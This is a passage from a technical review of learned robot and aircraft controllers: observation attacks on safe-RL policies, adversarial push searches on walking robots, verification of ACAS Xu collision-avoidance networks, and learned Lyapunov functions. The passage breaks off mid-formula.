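Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, tested four of the policies released by Liu and colleagues and one for MetaDrive, a driving simulator. They computed observation errors without access to the policies' networks, using 20 recorded safe episodes per policy and a simulator of the task. For comparison, they ran each policy without errors, with random errors, and with errors from methods that have access to the network. They averaged each result over 50 episodes of up to 1,001 steps for MetaDrive and 300 for the other tasks.

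| Task | Range of error sizes tested | Cost without errors | Cost at smallest size | Cost at largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | 0.003–0.007 | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |
| CarCircle | 0.05–0.20 | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.05–0.20 | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | 0.05–0.20 | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| DroneCircle | 0.01–0.05 | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |

At the largest error size, the policies for CarRun and DroneRun broke a limit in about 85% of the 300 steps. Across the 15 combinations of task and error size, the computed errors did more harm than random ones in 12. In seven of those 12, they also did more harm than errors computed from the policy's own estimates of future cost and reward.

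Random errors were harmful too. In a separate test with 20 episodes per task, independent uniform errors of up to 0.10 raised the average cost well above the training limit of 5, to 39.1 on CarCircle, 34.0 on CarRun, 11.7 on DroneCircle and 128.8 on DroneRun. On DroneRun, random errors of this size did more harm than the computed ones, which led to an average cost of 65.6. These policies can therefore fail without an adversary if real sensor errors are this large.

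An operator who watches only the reward could miss the failure. On MetaDrive, the reward fell by only 4%, from 256.5 to 246.7, at the largest error size. On DroneRun, it rose from 829 to 964 as the errors grew, while the cost rose from 8.68 to 256.14. Both rewards are below the 1,137 earned without errors, but the shortfall was smaller when violations were far more frequent. In the 2022 tests on CarRun, the reward rose above its normal level, from 561 to 625, while the cost rose from 0.16 to 184. In this task, driving faster earns more reward, even above the speed limit.

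The total cost can also be low when a controller fails. For DroneCircle, Fan and colleagues report costs only up to an error of 0.05, because larger errors often ended the episode early. As the error grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The violation rate per step nearly tripled, but the shorter episodes left less time for violations to add up. On MetaDrive, a collision ends the episode without adding to the cost, because only speeding counts towards it.

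### Why a low cost leaves little margin

A likely reason for these policies' fragility is that the cost is 1 beyond a limit and 0 everywhere else. With a speed limit of 1.5, driving at 1.49 has zero cost and earns more reward than driving at 1.3. Training on accurate measurements therefore favours speeds just below the limit, where a slightly low speed reading is enough to cause a violation. The proof that an optimal policy reaches its cost limit does not explain the fragility, because these policies were well below theirs when measurements had no errors.

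CarRun policies trained with FOCOPS, another method for average-cost limits, support this explanation. They drove more slowly than the ordinary policy and earned rewards of 721 to 794, compared with its 853. They had no violations under computed errors of size up to 0.10. At 0.20, their costs were 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy. The reactor designs create such a margin deliberately, by tightening the limits by the amount calculated to be necessary.

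Adversarial training also creates a margin, but only for errors of about the size used in training. Fan and colleagues tested the adversarially trained policies from 2022 with errors of 0.10, two to four times the size used in training. On CarCircle, policies trained against computed errors had costs of 65 and 67, compared with 97 for the ordinary policy. On DroneRun, they did worse than the ordinary policy, with costs of 108 and 210 compared with 66.

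Another defence penalises the policy for changing its actions when its input changes slightly. One version had a cost of only 0.8 on CarCircle in this test. In the 2022 tests, however, the same kind of policy had an average cost of 91 under errors half as large. A low cost under one search method therefore does not rule out harmful errors.

Fan and colleagues also drove a small wheeled robot around an indoor track, with errors applied to the encoded camera image and the measured motion. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 segments under the computed errors, in none of 20 without errors, and in none of five under random errors of the same size. Five segments are limited evidence, because a true exit rate of 45% would still produce no exits about 5% of the time. The robot also stayed on the track in nine segments with random errors twice as large, so random errors appear less harmful on this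 robot than in the simulations. All these tests altered only the policy's input, unlike the physical pushes on the walking robot in the next section.

### A stability bound from a finite number of runs

A limit on cost per episode does not apply after the episode ends, so it cannot establish stability. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to establish mean-square stability from M recorded trajectories of T steps, without a model of the plant. Mean-square stability means that the average of ‖x_k‖² goes to zero.

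Let c(x) be ‖x‖² capped at a constant C, and let L be a learned Lyapunov function with 0 ≤ L(x) ≤ b · c(x). For some a > 0, the average over all recorded steps must satisfy

average of [L(x_{k+1}) − L(x_k) + a · c(x_k)] ≤ −ε.

One inequality on the data thus replaces a check at every state. The trajectories must also be long enough:

T ≥ ((a + b)C / ε)^(1/(1−s)).

The number s, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the distribution of states settles. The theorem then gives stability with a probability of at least

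1 − exp(−2M · ((ε − 2(a + b)C · T^(s−1)) / ((a + 2b)C))²).

However, no data can meet both conditions. The changes in L along a trajectory add up to its final value minus its initial value. Since L lies between 0 and bC, its average change per step is at least −bC/T. The first condition therefore requires T ≤ bC/ε. The second requires T to be at least (a + b)C/ε, which is larger than bC/ε, and the exponent raises this requirement further.

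Han and colleagues use a = 0.005, C = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001 for a simulated cart with a pole, and b is at least 0.01. They trained on 20 trajectories of up to 250 steps. With b = 0.01, the first condition allows at most 100,000 steps and the second requires more than 150,000, so the theorem as stated cannot certify this controller or any other.

The evidence for the method is its performance in simulation, where it brought the cart and pole to rest from several starting positions, while a standard algorithm left the cart away from its target and the pole swinging. The training algorithm also stops when its own trajectories satisfy the first condition, so a corrected theorem would still need fresh trajectories for the final check.

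The probability in such a theorem is over the random draw of the M trajectories, so it is a confidence in the sense of the first section. It is not the share of runs that settle or the share of disturbances that the controller withstands. All the trajectories come from one closed loop with fixed random behaviour. A sensor that consistently reads 0.05 too low changes that behaviour, so trajectories recorded with an accurate sensor would not support a stability claim for the loop with the biased sensor.

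## A walking robot that passed its field tests

ANYmal is a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich. Miki and colleagues presented one of its learned policies in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022). The winning team used this policy in the Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Shi, Zhang and colleagues report in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) that the policy rarely fails in the real world, but they made it lose its balance on flat ground using sensor errors and speed commands that they considered realistic for normal use. The simulated robots in the previous section also failed under sensor errors, but their policies had no comparable field record.

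### Training on random physics and pushes

Engineers train most walking policies in simulation, where falls do no damage, and use the domain randomisation described earlier to prepare them for the real world. The simulator randomises the properties of the robot and the ground, adds noise to the measurements and pushes the robot during the run.

*RPL* (2026), a training method for humanoid robots, gives typical ranges. The friction coefficient varies between 0.5 and 1.25, the body weighs up to 1 kilogram less or 3 kilograms more than its nominal weight, and commands reach the motors up to 20 milliseconds late. *HuMBLE* (2026), also for humanoids, adds Gaussian noise to the robot's measurements of its own motion and applies random shoves to the torso.

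Because training optimises an average over these draws, a sequence of pushes that always causes a fall has almost no effect on the trained controller if the computer almost never draws it. Test runs drawn from the same distribution will almost never include that sequence either.

The main difficulty is the number of possible push sequences. A 20-second run with a new push every 0.02 seconds contains 1,000 pushes. If a fall requires 20 particular pushes to all point left instead of right, a random sequence meets this condition about once in a million runs.

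### Why random pushes rarely add up

A plant with one state shows how large the gap between random and worst-case disturbances can be. Let

x⁺ = 0.95x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

This plant is stable, and the effect of each push fades by 5% per step. Starting from zero, the state is a weighted sum of all past pushes:

x_k = w_{k−1} + 0.95 · w_{k−2} + 0.95² · w_{k−3} + …

If the pushes are independent and uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, each has a standard deviation of 0.1/√3 = 0.0577. The variances of independent pushes add up, so the standard deviation of the state approaches

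0.0577 · √(1 + 0.95² + 0.95⁴ + …) = 0.0577 · 3.20 = 0.185.

With a constant push of 0.1, the weights themselves add up, and the state approaches

0.1 · (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 0.1 · 20 = 2.0.

This is almost 11 standard deviations from zero, although no single push exceeds the limit. The constant push takes the state past 1.0 in 14 steps. Under independent pushes, the state has less than a one in two million chance of being above 1.0 at any given step. An engineer who simulates a million random steps will therefore probably never see a deviation even half as large as the worst one.

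Adding a constant push to the tests would reveal the problem here, but not in every plant. In x⁺ = −0.95x + w, with no push, the state changes sign at every step. A constant push of 0.1 makes the state settle at about 0.05. If the push instead changes sign in time with the state, the state's magnitude grows to 2.0. This is resonance, which also makes a swing go higher when it is pushed in rhythm.

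Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, found the same effect in a neural network that balances a pole on a cart. In a linearised model of the cart and pole, they added an error of at most 0.07 degrees to each measurement of the pole's angle. In a million steps with random errors, the angle had a standard deviation of 0.015 degrees and never exceeded 0.073 degrees. They then calculated how an error at each step would affect the final angle, and gave every error the sign that increased it. These errors excited a resonance of the closed loop, and after 2,500 steps, or 50 seconds, the angle reached 0.44 degrees, about 29 standard deviations from zero. The pole was still far from falling, but the random simulation had underestimated the largest deviation by a factor of six.

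Wang and colleagues concluded that random simulation cannot certify such a controller, and combined their search with a verifier, which can prove that no failure exists within stated limits.

### Searching within realistic limits

A walking robot has many joints and repeatedly makes and breaks contact with the ground, so no short formula gives the worst sequence of disturbances. Shi and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a second neural network to find harmful sequences. This network receives the robot's state at every step and chooses the next disturbance, and it is rewarded for making the robot fall.

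They chose limits to keep the disturbances realistic. For the competition policy, the search could vary:

- the speed command, by up to 0.5 metres per second forwards or sideways and 0.5 radians per second in turning
- the error in the robot's estimate of its own orientation, up to 3 degrees about each axis
- outside forces on the feet, up to 15 newtons in each direction, about the weight of a 1.5-litre bottle of water.

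None of these could change by more than a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, and the training method also favoured smooth sequences. The limit of 3 degrees came from motion-capture measurements, which showed peak orientation errors of almost 3 degrees when the robot walked on flat indoor ground. Such errors tend to grow on slippery or uneven ground.

Shi and colleagues first compared the search with standard push tests on a simpler policy that walks without terrain information. The simulated robot walked forwards on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second, and the pushes on its body could reach 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. The standard tests were a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes of maximum strength in random directions, and a random impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None of them caused a failure in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned sequences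 made the robot fall every time.

A thousand successes in one of these tests give the 0.69% bound from the first section, but only for that test's distribution of pushes. The standard tests included constant pushes, so persistence alone does not explain why the search network's pushes were dangerous. The network could also adapt each push to the robot's current movement, which a preset test cannot do.

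People also struggled to find these failures. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with robotics backgrounds five minutes each to make the simple policy fall, using joysticks to control the pushes and some of the speed commands. Three succeeded, after 4.0 to 11.5 seconds of walking on average. A search network that could make only five changes per second and had no access to the joint measurements took 1.4 seconds.

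### The competition policy on flat ground

Shi and colleagues then tested the competition policy on flat ground, in simulation and on the real robot. They applied only the speed commands and orientation errors, and left out the outside forces, which they could not reproduce accurately in the laboratory.

The simulated robot fell under errors of up to 3 degrees. The real robot lost its balance in the same way, and the experimenters stopped the test just before it fell to avoid damaging it. When they scaled the errors down to at most 2 degrees, the robot stayed up both in simulation and on hardware. The 100% failure rate applies only to the simpler policy. For the competition policy, the result shows that a harmful sequence exists and transfers from simulation to hardware.

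Within the limits, the search could not make the competition policy fall using commands, orientation errors or foot forces alone. It succeeded with every combination of two and with all three together, so testing one kind of disturbance at a time would not have revealed these failures.

Terrain can make a failure easier to cause. In simulations with stairs, the search network first turned the robot to face a step at an unfavourable angle and then made it fall there.

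Controllers that aren't learned can have this weakness too. Shi and colleagues also used the method on an open-source model predictive controller for another four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, and made the robot fall in simulation with commands and orientation errors in the same ranges.

### Retraining on the failures found

Engineers can add harmful sequences to the training data. Shi and colleagues continued training the competition policy in simulation, where each run had a 5% chance of containing learned disturbances instead of random ones. They kept this share small because too many learned disturbances can make a policy overcautious.

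They then trained a new search network against the improved policy. It found no sequence that made the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The real robot also withstood the new sequences while an operator gave it additional pushes. The retrained policy recovered on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original policy quickly lost its balance.

The improvement had little downside on ordinary terrain. Across flat ground, rough ground, stairs and random stones, the average error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 metres per second, and the average joint torque rose by at most 0.42 newton-metres.

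Results for the simpler policy show why failing to find a fall does not prove that the robot cannot fall. Shi and colleagues first limited the search to pushes toward one side, and retrained the policy on the falls it found. When they allowed pushes to both sides, the robot fell again in a new search, mainly from pushes the other way. In a related experiment, a second round of retraining made the policy more resistant to pushes in both directions.

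This example was deliberately simple, and the missing direction was easy to guess. It may be less obvious with dozens of measurements and several kinds of disturbance. A search network also tends to settle on one strategy per training run, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee finding every weakness. For example, they did not search for errors in the policy's 208 measurements of terrain height.

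Shi and colleagues used domain randomisation, training a policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times per second. The policy tolerated stronger learned pushes than one trained without random pushes, but it still fell under learned pushes within the 100-newton limit. Retraining on those learned pushes further raised the force it could withstand.

### What the field record is worth

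The competition policy's success in the field is evidence of how often a robot will fall on similar terrain, and an owner who wants to know this learns more from many successful walks than from one harmful sequence. *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022) describes the policy's deployment in a variety of natural environments, and newer policies do more. In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026), a single policy took a robot over stairs, hurdles, gaps and fallen branches, and reached speeds of up to 6 metres per second.

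That sequence may also be extremely rare. Shi and colleagues call the risk of meeting such failures in operation "non-negligible", but their evidence concerns the size and smoothness of the errors. They did not measure how often errors occur in a harmful order together with harmful speed commands, which an operator or route planner has no reason to choose.

Testing with independent noise, on the other hand, probably underestimates the risk. A foot slip disturbs the robot and increases its orientation error at the same moment, when the robot is already least stable. Errors in the field are therefore correlated with each other and with the robot's movement. The failure rate under such errors probably lies between the rates for random noise and for the learned sequences, which is a very wide range.

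### Later results on legged robots

*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the finding on a humanoid, the Unitree G1. The paper's search could alter measurements, motor commands and motor strength, but it was penalized for every step it intervened in. It learned to leave the robot alone on flat ground and to intervene as the robot approached stairs. Random and learned disturbances had the same limits in the tests. The table gives success rates in simulation.

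| Training | Random disturbances | Learned disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Learned disturbances | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The random tests separate the last two policies by only three percentage points, although one of them always failed under learned disturbances.

Training on learned disturbances also helped the real robot on ordinary terrain without deliberate disturbances. Zhang and colleagues ran 20 trials each on slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass. The policy trained with domain randomisation failed in 36 of the 100 trials, and the one trained on learned disturbances failed in 10. This is the best evidence so far that such searches find weaknesses that matter in practice, even if the exact sequences never occur.

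Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025), in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, searched for terrains that cause many different kinds of failure. They collected 930 difficult terrains for a simulated two-legged robot called Cassie. On 598 of them, the robot's pelvis hit the ground in at least one of 20 attempts. They also found that the robot consistently veered to one side on a narrow platform, but only when the platform was a particular width, which hand-made test terrains could easily have missed.

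A search in simulation can find only failures that the simulator reproduces. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) compares a simulated system with the target system it represents, and in one task finds cases where only the target system failed.

Many researchers still rely on preset tests. *HAFO* (2025) at least tests constant pushes and one-second pushes separately, and raises the force in eight directions until the humanoid loses stability. *SafeMind* (2026) tests a four-legged robot against four disturbances, including a 50-newton push, and reports no failures in 200 trials of each. At 99% confidence, these results support a failure probability of at most 2.3% for each preset disturbance.

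*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2026) also limited the force to 50 newtons, but a learned network set its direction and the point on the torso where it acted. The unprotected policy, on a simulated Unitree Go2, stayed safe in only 16% of 50 trials. The robots and policies differ, so this comparison does not show which controller is better.

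Oh and colleagues then added a safety filter. It uses a learned function V(x), which estimates the smallest safety margin the robot can maintain from state x under the worst allowed force. For each input the policy proposes, the filter estimates the margin that would remain after a harmful force generated by the learned network. If that margin is below a threshold that depends on V(x), the filter applies the nearest acceptable input instead.

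If V were exact and the force were the worst possible, the filter would provide a deterministic robust guarantee for every state where V(x) is at least zero. Neural networks approximate both, so the theorem that still applies covers only disturbance networks similar to the learned one, and it assumes that the learned one is the most harmful of them. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the filter, which supports a failure probability of at most 8.8% at 99% confidence. The tests used the same disturbance network as the filter's own predictions, so a different search for harmful forces might still find failures.

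Another approach is to estimate the disturbance while the robot walks. *PACE* (2026) and *ADAPT* (2026) both estimate the combined effect of outside forces and model errors on the joints and give this estimate to the policy. *ADAPT* tested a real humanoid's response to pushes and to weights of 1 to 4 kilograms attached to one hand.

The one-state plant shows why this helps against persistent disturbances. With an input added, the plant becomes x⁺ = 0.95x + u + w, and the controller computes the last disturbance from the model and applies its negative as u. A constant push then affects only the first time step, and the worst possible deviation falls from 2.0 to 0.2. The most harmful sequence is now a long push in one direction followed by a sudden push in the other, because the controller is still cancelling the old push when the new one arrives. Walking robots meet sudden changes of this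 kind at every footstep. *PACE* notes that contact with the ground acts as a step-like disturbance, which the guarantees of classical disturbance-rejection theory do not necessarily cover.

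## Collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft

A search for harmful disturbances, like the one on the walking robot, can find failures but cannot prove that none remain. A proof is more realistic when the policy has only a few inputs, because a computer can divide the full input range into small regions and check each one. Neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft, are a popular test case. Since 2017, researchers have proved many properties of these networks' individual outputs. But Bak and Tran found encounters in which the networks steer a simulated aircraft into a collision, even with perfect sensors (*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, 2022).

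### A table of advisories and its compressed copy

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that regulators have accepted as an international standard. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that its logic is a large table of numbers. Engineers compute the table from a Markov decision process, a model in which a controller chooses an action at each step and the result depends partly on chance. In this model, the other aircraft accelerates at random, and the pilot responds after a random delay. The model penalizes collisions heavily and alerts lightly.

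The computation starts at the time of a possible collision and works backwards. For each state and advisory, it averages the values of the states that could follow. In flight, the system issues the advisory with the best average. The table is therefore optimal on average, like the controller in Doyle's example, and does not rule out collisions.

The turn-advisory part of ACAS Xu uses seven variables: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It chooses one of five advisories: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which requires no turn. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the system's lookup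 table covers 120 million states and takes up over 2 gigabytes, even after engineers reduced it by a factor of 180. Older aircraft computers would need a version below about 120 megabytes.

Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4-megabyte network to reproduce the table's scores. It chose a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of the states. They then replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation, because these run about fifty times faster. They tested the small networks in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. The probability of a near mid-air collision (aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) was 1.45 per 10,000 encounters with the networks and 1.47 with the table.

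These are research networks that copy an early prototype. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe the accepted ACAS X logic as a table and mention neural compression only as recent research. Later studies often use even simpler open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,010 feet per second. A collision caused by a research network is therefore not evidence of a fault in the standard system.

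### Rules for a single output

An open-loop property concerns one run of the network. For example, the network must advise a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A closed-loop property, such as avoiding a collision, concerns the whole encounter, in which the system issues a new advisory every second and each turn changes the next input.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method for proving open-loop properties and applied it to the ACAS Xu networks. Each unit in these networks outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so for any given pattern of active units, the network is a set of linear equations. The program searches for an input in a stated region that satisfies these equations and violates the property. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input in the region. The search is difficult because 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ conceivable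 patterns of activity, and the program has to rule out most of them in large groups.

The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. An annual competition still uses them as a benchmark. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), as in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the benchmark tests four rules on all 45 networks and six rules on one network each, for a total of 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check. Other researchers compute the probability that a network breaks a rule instead of checking whether it ever does. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on this probability for one of the ten rules. This result is still open-loop, since the analysis does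 not follow the aircraft after the advisory.

### Bounding the probability of a collision

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) combines open-loop checks with a model of how the aircraft move. It uses networks for the vertical system, VCAS, which has nine possible advisories.

A program first divides the states into cells. For each cell c, a verifier finds a set A(c) that contains every advisory the network could issue anywhere in the cell. If the set has more than one member, the program splits the cell and checks the parts, down to a minimum size. Most of the small cells therefore lie along the boundaries between advisories.

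The second step is probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability that a random system ever reaches a given set of states. Cells that overlap with a near mid-air collision get the value P(c) = 1. For every other cell,

P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ pᵢ · (largest P among the cells that outcome i could lead to).

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, such as a particular pair of accelerations. Suppose a cell allows two advisories, each with three outcomes of probability 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the worst next cells have values of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.10 for the first advisory and 0.04, 0.02 and 0.12 for the second, the risks are 0.033 and 0.05. P(c) is the larger risk, 0.05, even if the network issues the second advisory only in one corner of the cell. P(c) is therefore at least as high as the true probability from any state in the cell.

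With large cells, this caution makes the bound useless. In a version with a fixed vertical speed for the intruder, 340,000 cells gave a bound of 1. Splitting the cells where the next values differed most raised the count to 12 million and lowered the bound to 0.027. The full calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. It bounds the probability of a near mid-air collision at 6.05% for every state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. If both aircraft are in level flight and there has been no earlier alert, the bound is 4.73%.

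The proof covers every starting state and uses no test samples, so it needs no confidence level. The probabilities come entirely from the model, in which the network always receives the true state. Each second, the intruder accelerates upwards at g/8, downwards at g/8 or not at all, with equal probability. The pilot responds one second late and, during an alert, accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

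That response is deliberately pessimistic, but the intruder's modelled behaviour may not be. The model draws the intruder's acceleration independently each second, so an upward acceleration lasting ten seconds has a probability of 1 in 59,049. A real aircraft that starts to climb may well keep accelerating for several seconds, which could do much more harm, as the constant push did in the one-dimensional plant. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that a proof against all possible accelerations would probably fail, since some unlikely sequence would cause a collision.

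### Searching backwards from a collision

Reachability analysis computes all the states a system can reach from a given set. In the forward version, a program takes a set of starting states, determines which advisories the network could issue and moves the set one second ahead. The true set soon has a complicated shape, so many programs enclose it in a simpler one, and the excess grows with each step. For example, if a program turns a square by 1.5 degrees each second and encloses the result in a new upright square, the square is 4.6 times as wide after a minute, although the true set has only rotated. The enclosing set may then include collisions that cannot happen.

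Bak and Tran work backwards from collisions. They assume conditions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the aircraft follows every advisory immediately and exactly. A system that is safe in general must also be safe under these conditions.

They also round the state before it enters the network, at first to 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so the program can simply run it on each of them. The search has four steps:

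1. Divide all collision states into pieces, 1,267,200 in the first attempt, and attach a last advisory to each piece.
2. Compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, if they reached the piece under that advisory.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the network would have issued it.
4. Repeat from those states until none remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.

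If no states remain for any piece, the rounded system is safe. If the search gets beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a path from an ordinary starting state to a collision. Bak and Tran then run the original networks from the same start without rounding. If no collision occurs, the program rounds more finely and searches again.

The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred with the original networks. In one, the intruder flies at 1,113 feet per second, close to the speed of sound, and the aircraft at 140. The network advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder is in range. After 56 seconds of right turns, the two are 309 feet apart. The published starting state implies that the collision was avoidable within the existing range, although Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help. A weak right turn curves across the intruder's path, but a strong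 turn in either direction, begun at the same moment and held, would have kept the aircraft more than 2,500 feet from that path.

Another encounter is more worrying because the system causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. It would pass about 4,260 feet away if the aircraft kept flying straight at 114 feet per second, but the network advises right turns for almost a minute, which bring the aircraft within 254 feet of the intruder.

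Bak and Tran proved safety for a narrower range of speeds. When the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, their search finds no path to a collision after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies to the rounded system, so an engineer relying on it would have to keep the rounding in flight. At 964 feet per second, the original networks allow a collision.

### Why an accurate copy can still collide

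A 2.02% error rate over 120 million states means 2.4 million wrong advisories. The large network was less accurate where the table advises a turn, choosing the same advisory in only 90% to 94% of those states. As with the networks that imitate MPC, an early error also changes which states the network encounters next.

The simulated collision rate is also an average, so it can improve even if the system causes new collisions, as long as it prevents more. Random tests also rarely include the dangerous combinations. When Bak and Tran drew starting states uniformly from the operating range, 1.5 million runs at equal altitude produced 17 collisions on average, or one in 88,000. With an altitude difference that shrinks during the encounter, the rate was about one in 21 million. In 150 million random runs at equal altitude, no aircraft faster than 452 feet per second collided, but the backward search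 found a collision at 882 feet per second.

Even a network that copied the table perfectly might not be safe, because in simulations by Julian and colleagues, the table led to about as many collisions as the networks did. Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so we cannot tell from their results whether a failure came from a copying error or from a fault in the table.

One of Bak and Tran's encounters suggests a copying error. It lasts 159 seconds, and after 142 seconds the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values mean directly behind, but the network's input jumps across its whole range. They consider this jump the likely cause of the collision. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump makes HCAS harder to learn than VCAS, which has no angles among its inputs.

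Christensen and colleagues remove the copying errors by running the network on every state in the table and storing the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. Their VCAS networks are right in 97.77% of states, which leaves about 800,000 corrections to store. In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest entry in the table and looks for a correction before it uses the network. It therefore agrees with the table at every entry, which helps with aviation certification, but it also reproduces any collision that the table would cause. Because the system rounds its inputs, Bak and Tran's backward search could in principle check it for collisions.

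### Closed-loop proofs in 2025 and 2026

Open-loop checks of the ACAS Xu networks are now routine, but closed-loop proofs remain much more limited. A 2023 comparison of methods for air-to-air collision avoidance, cited by Christensen and colleagues, concluded that no existing tool was both complete (always finding either a proof or a counterexample) and able to handle large problems.

The yearly ARCH competition tests programs that verify closed loops with neural controllers. Bak and Tran cite its 2021 report as an example of proofs for a single network and a small set of starting states. ACAS Xu is harder because it switches between 45 networks and has a very large set of starting states. *Closing the Loop* (2026) compares tools on the competition's nine problems from 2025. In one, a car must keep a safe distance from a vehicle that brakes abruptly. The car's controller has five layers of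 20 units, compared with six layers of 50 units in each ACAS Xu network.

### What sensor error does to a proof

The collisions that Bak and Tran found remain possible under any bound on sensor error that includes zero. But their proof for fast aircraft no longer applies if the measured state can differ from the true one. The backward search must then keep every earlier state in which some allowed measurement would have produced the advisory. This leaves more possible paths, and some may lead back to an ordinary starting state.

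The method of Katz and colleagues would need a similar change, so that A(c) contains every advisory the network could issue for any measurement of a state in the cell. Near a boundary between left-turn and right-turn advisories, both methods would have to allow for measurement errors that make the advisory alternate. The turns could then cancel out, and the aircraft would fly almost straight towards the intruder.

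An earlier proof for HCAS used a forward method that can account for sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay. Bak and Tran report that this proof took 227 processor-hours and 74 million regions, even though it fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second and used smaller networks. With perfect sensors and rounded inputs, their own method proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at these speeds in about a minute.

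A proof for random sensor errors would not have to assume the worst case, but it would need a realistic error distribution. Katz, Moss and colleagues note that bearing errors are correlated over time, so drawing each error independently would not be realistic.

ACAS X weights several possible states by their probability and chooses the advisory with the best average score. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be slightly to the left or slightly to the right. If it is on the left, a right turn scores 10, a left turn scores −30 and not turning scores 0. If it is on the right, the scores for the two turns are reversed. A turn is best in either state, but each turn averages −10 across the two states, compared with 0 for not turning, so the system advises no turn. A rule that requires a turn can therefore hold for each individual input to the network and still fail in the complete system.

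## Learned controllers with verified Lyapunov functions

When a controller only has to bring a plant to a fixed target, a Lyapunov function V reduces the proof to a single step from each state, whereas proofs of collision avoidance have to follow an encounter second by second. Donti and colleagues obtained a quadratic V from matrix inequalities. Engineers can also train V as a second neural network alongside the policy, then use a verifier to prove that V decreases at each step.

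### Training the policy and the function together

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) follow a typical procedure in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. They use two plants with two states each, a pendulum that must balance upright and a vehicle that must follow a circular path. The networks are small, with 177 weights for the policy and between 321 and 342 for the Lyapunov function V.

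Training both networks from random weights often fails, since a random policy may make the closed loop unstable, and then no V can fall along its trajectories. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore start by training the policy to imitate an LQR controller for the linearised plant. They then train V to fit this policy. In the last phase they adjust both networks to reduce the average of

max(0, V(x⁺) − V(x) + δ), with x⁺ = f(x, π(x)),

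over the training states. A state adds nothing to this loss once V falls there by at least δ.

Every ten passes through the data, the algorithm searches for counterexamples, which are states where V does not fall. It starts from random states, takes gradient steps that increase V(x⁺) − V(x), and adds the counterexamples it finds to the training data. After 500 passes, a verifier checks the whole region, and any violations it finds are also added to the data for another round of training. With an ordinary network as V, training on the pendulum task took 5.4 rounds on average.

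V must also be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and the design of the network can ensure this. One of their designs, the PLNet, computes

V(x) = ½ ‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

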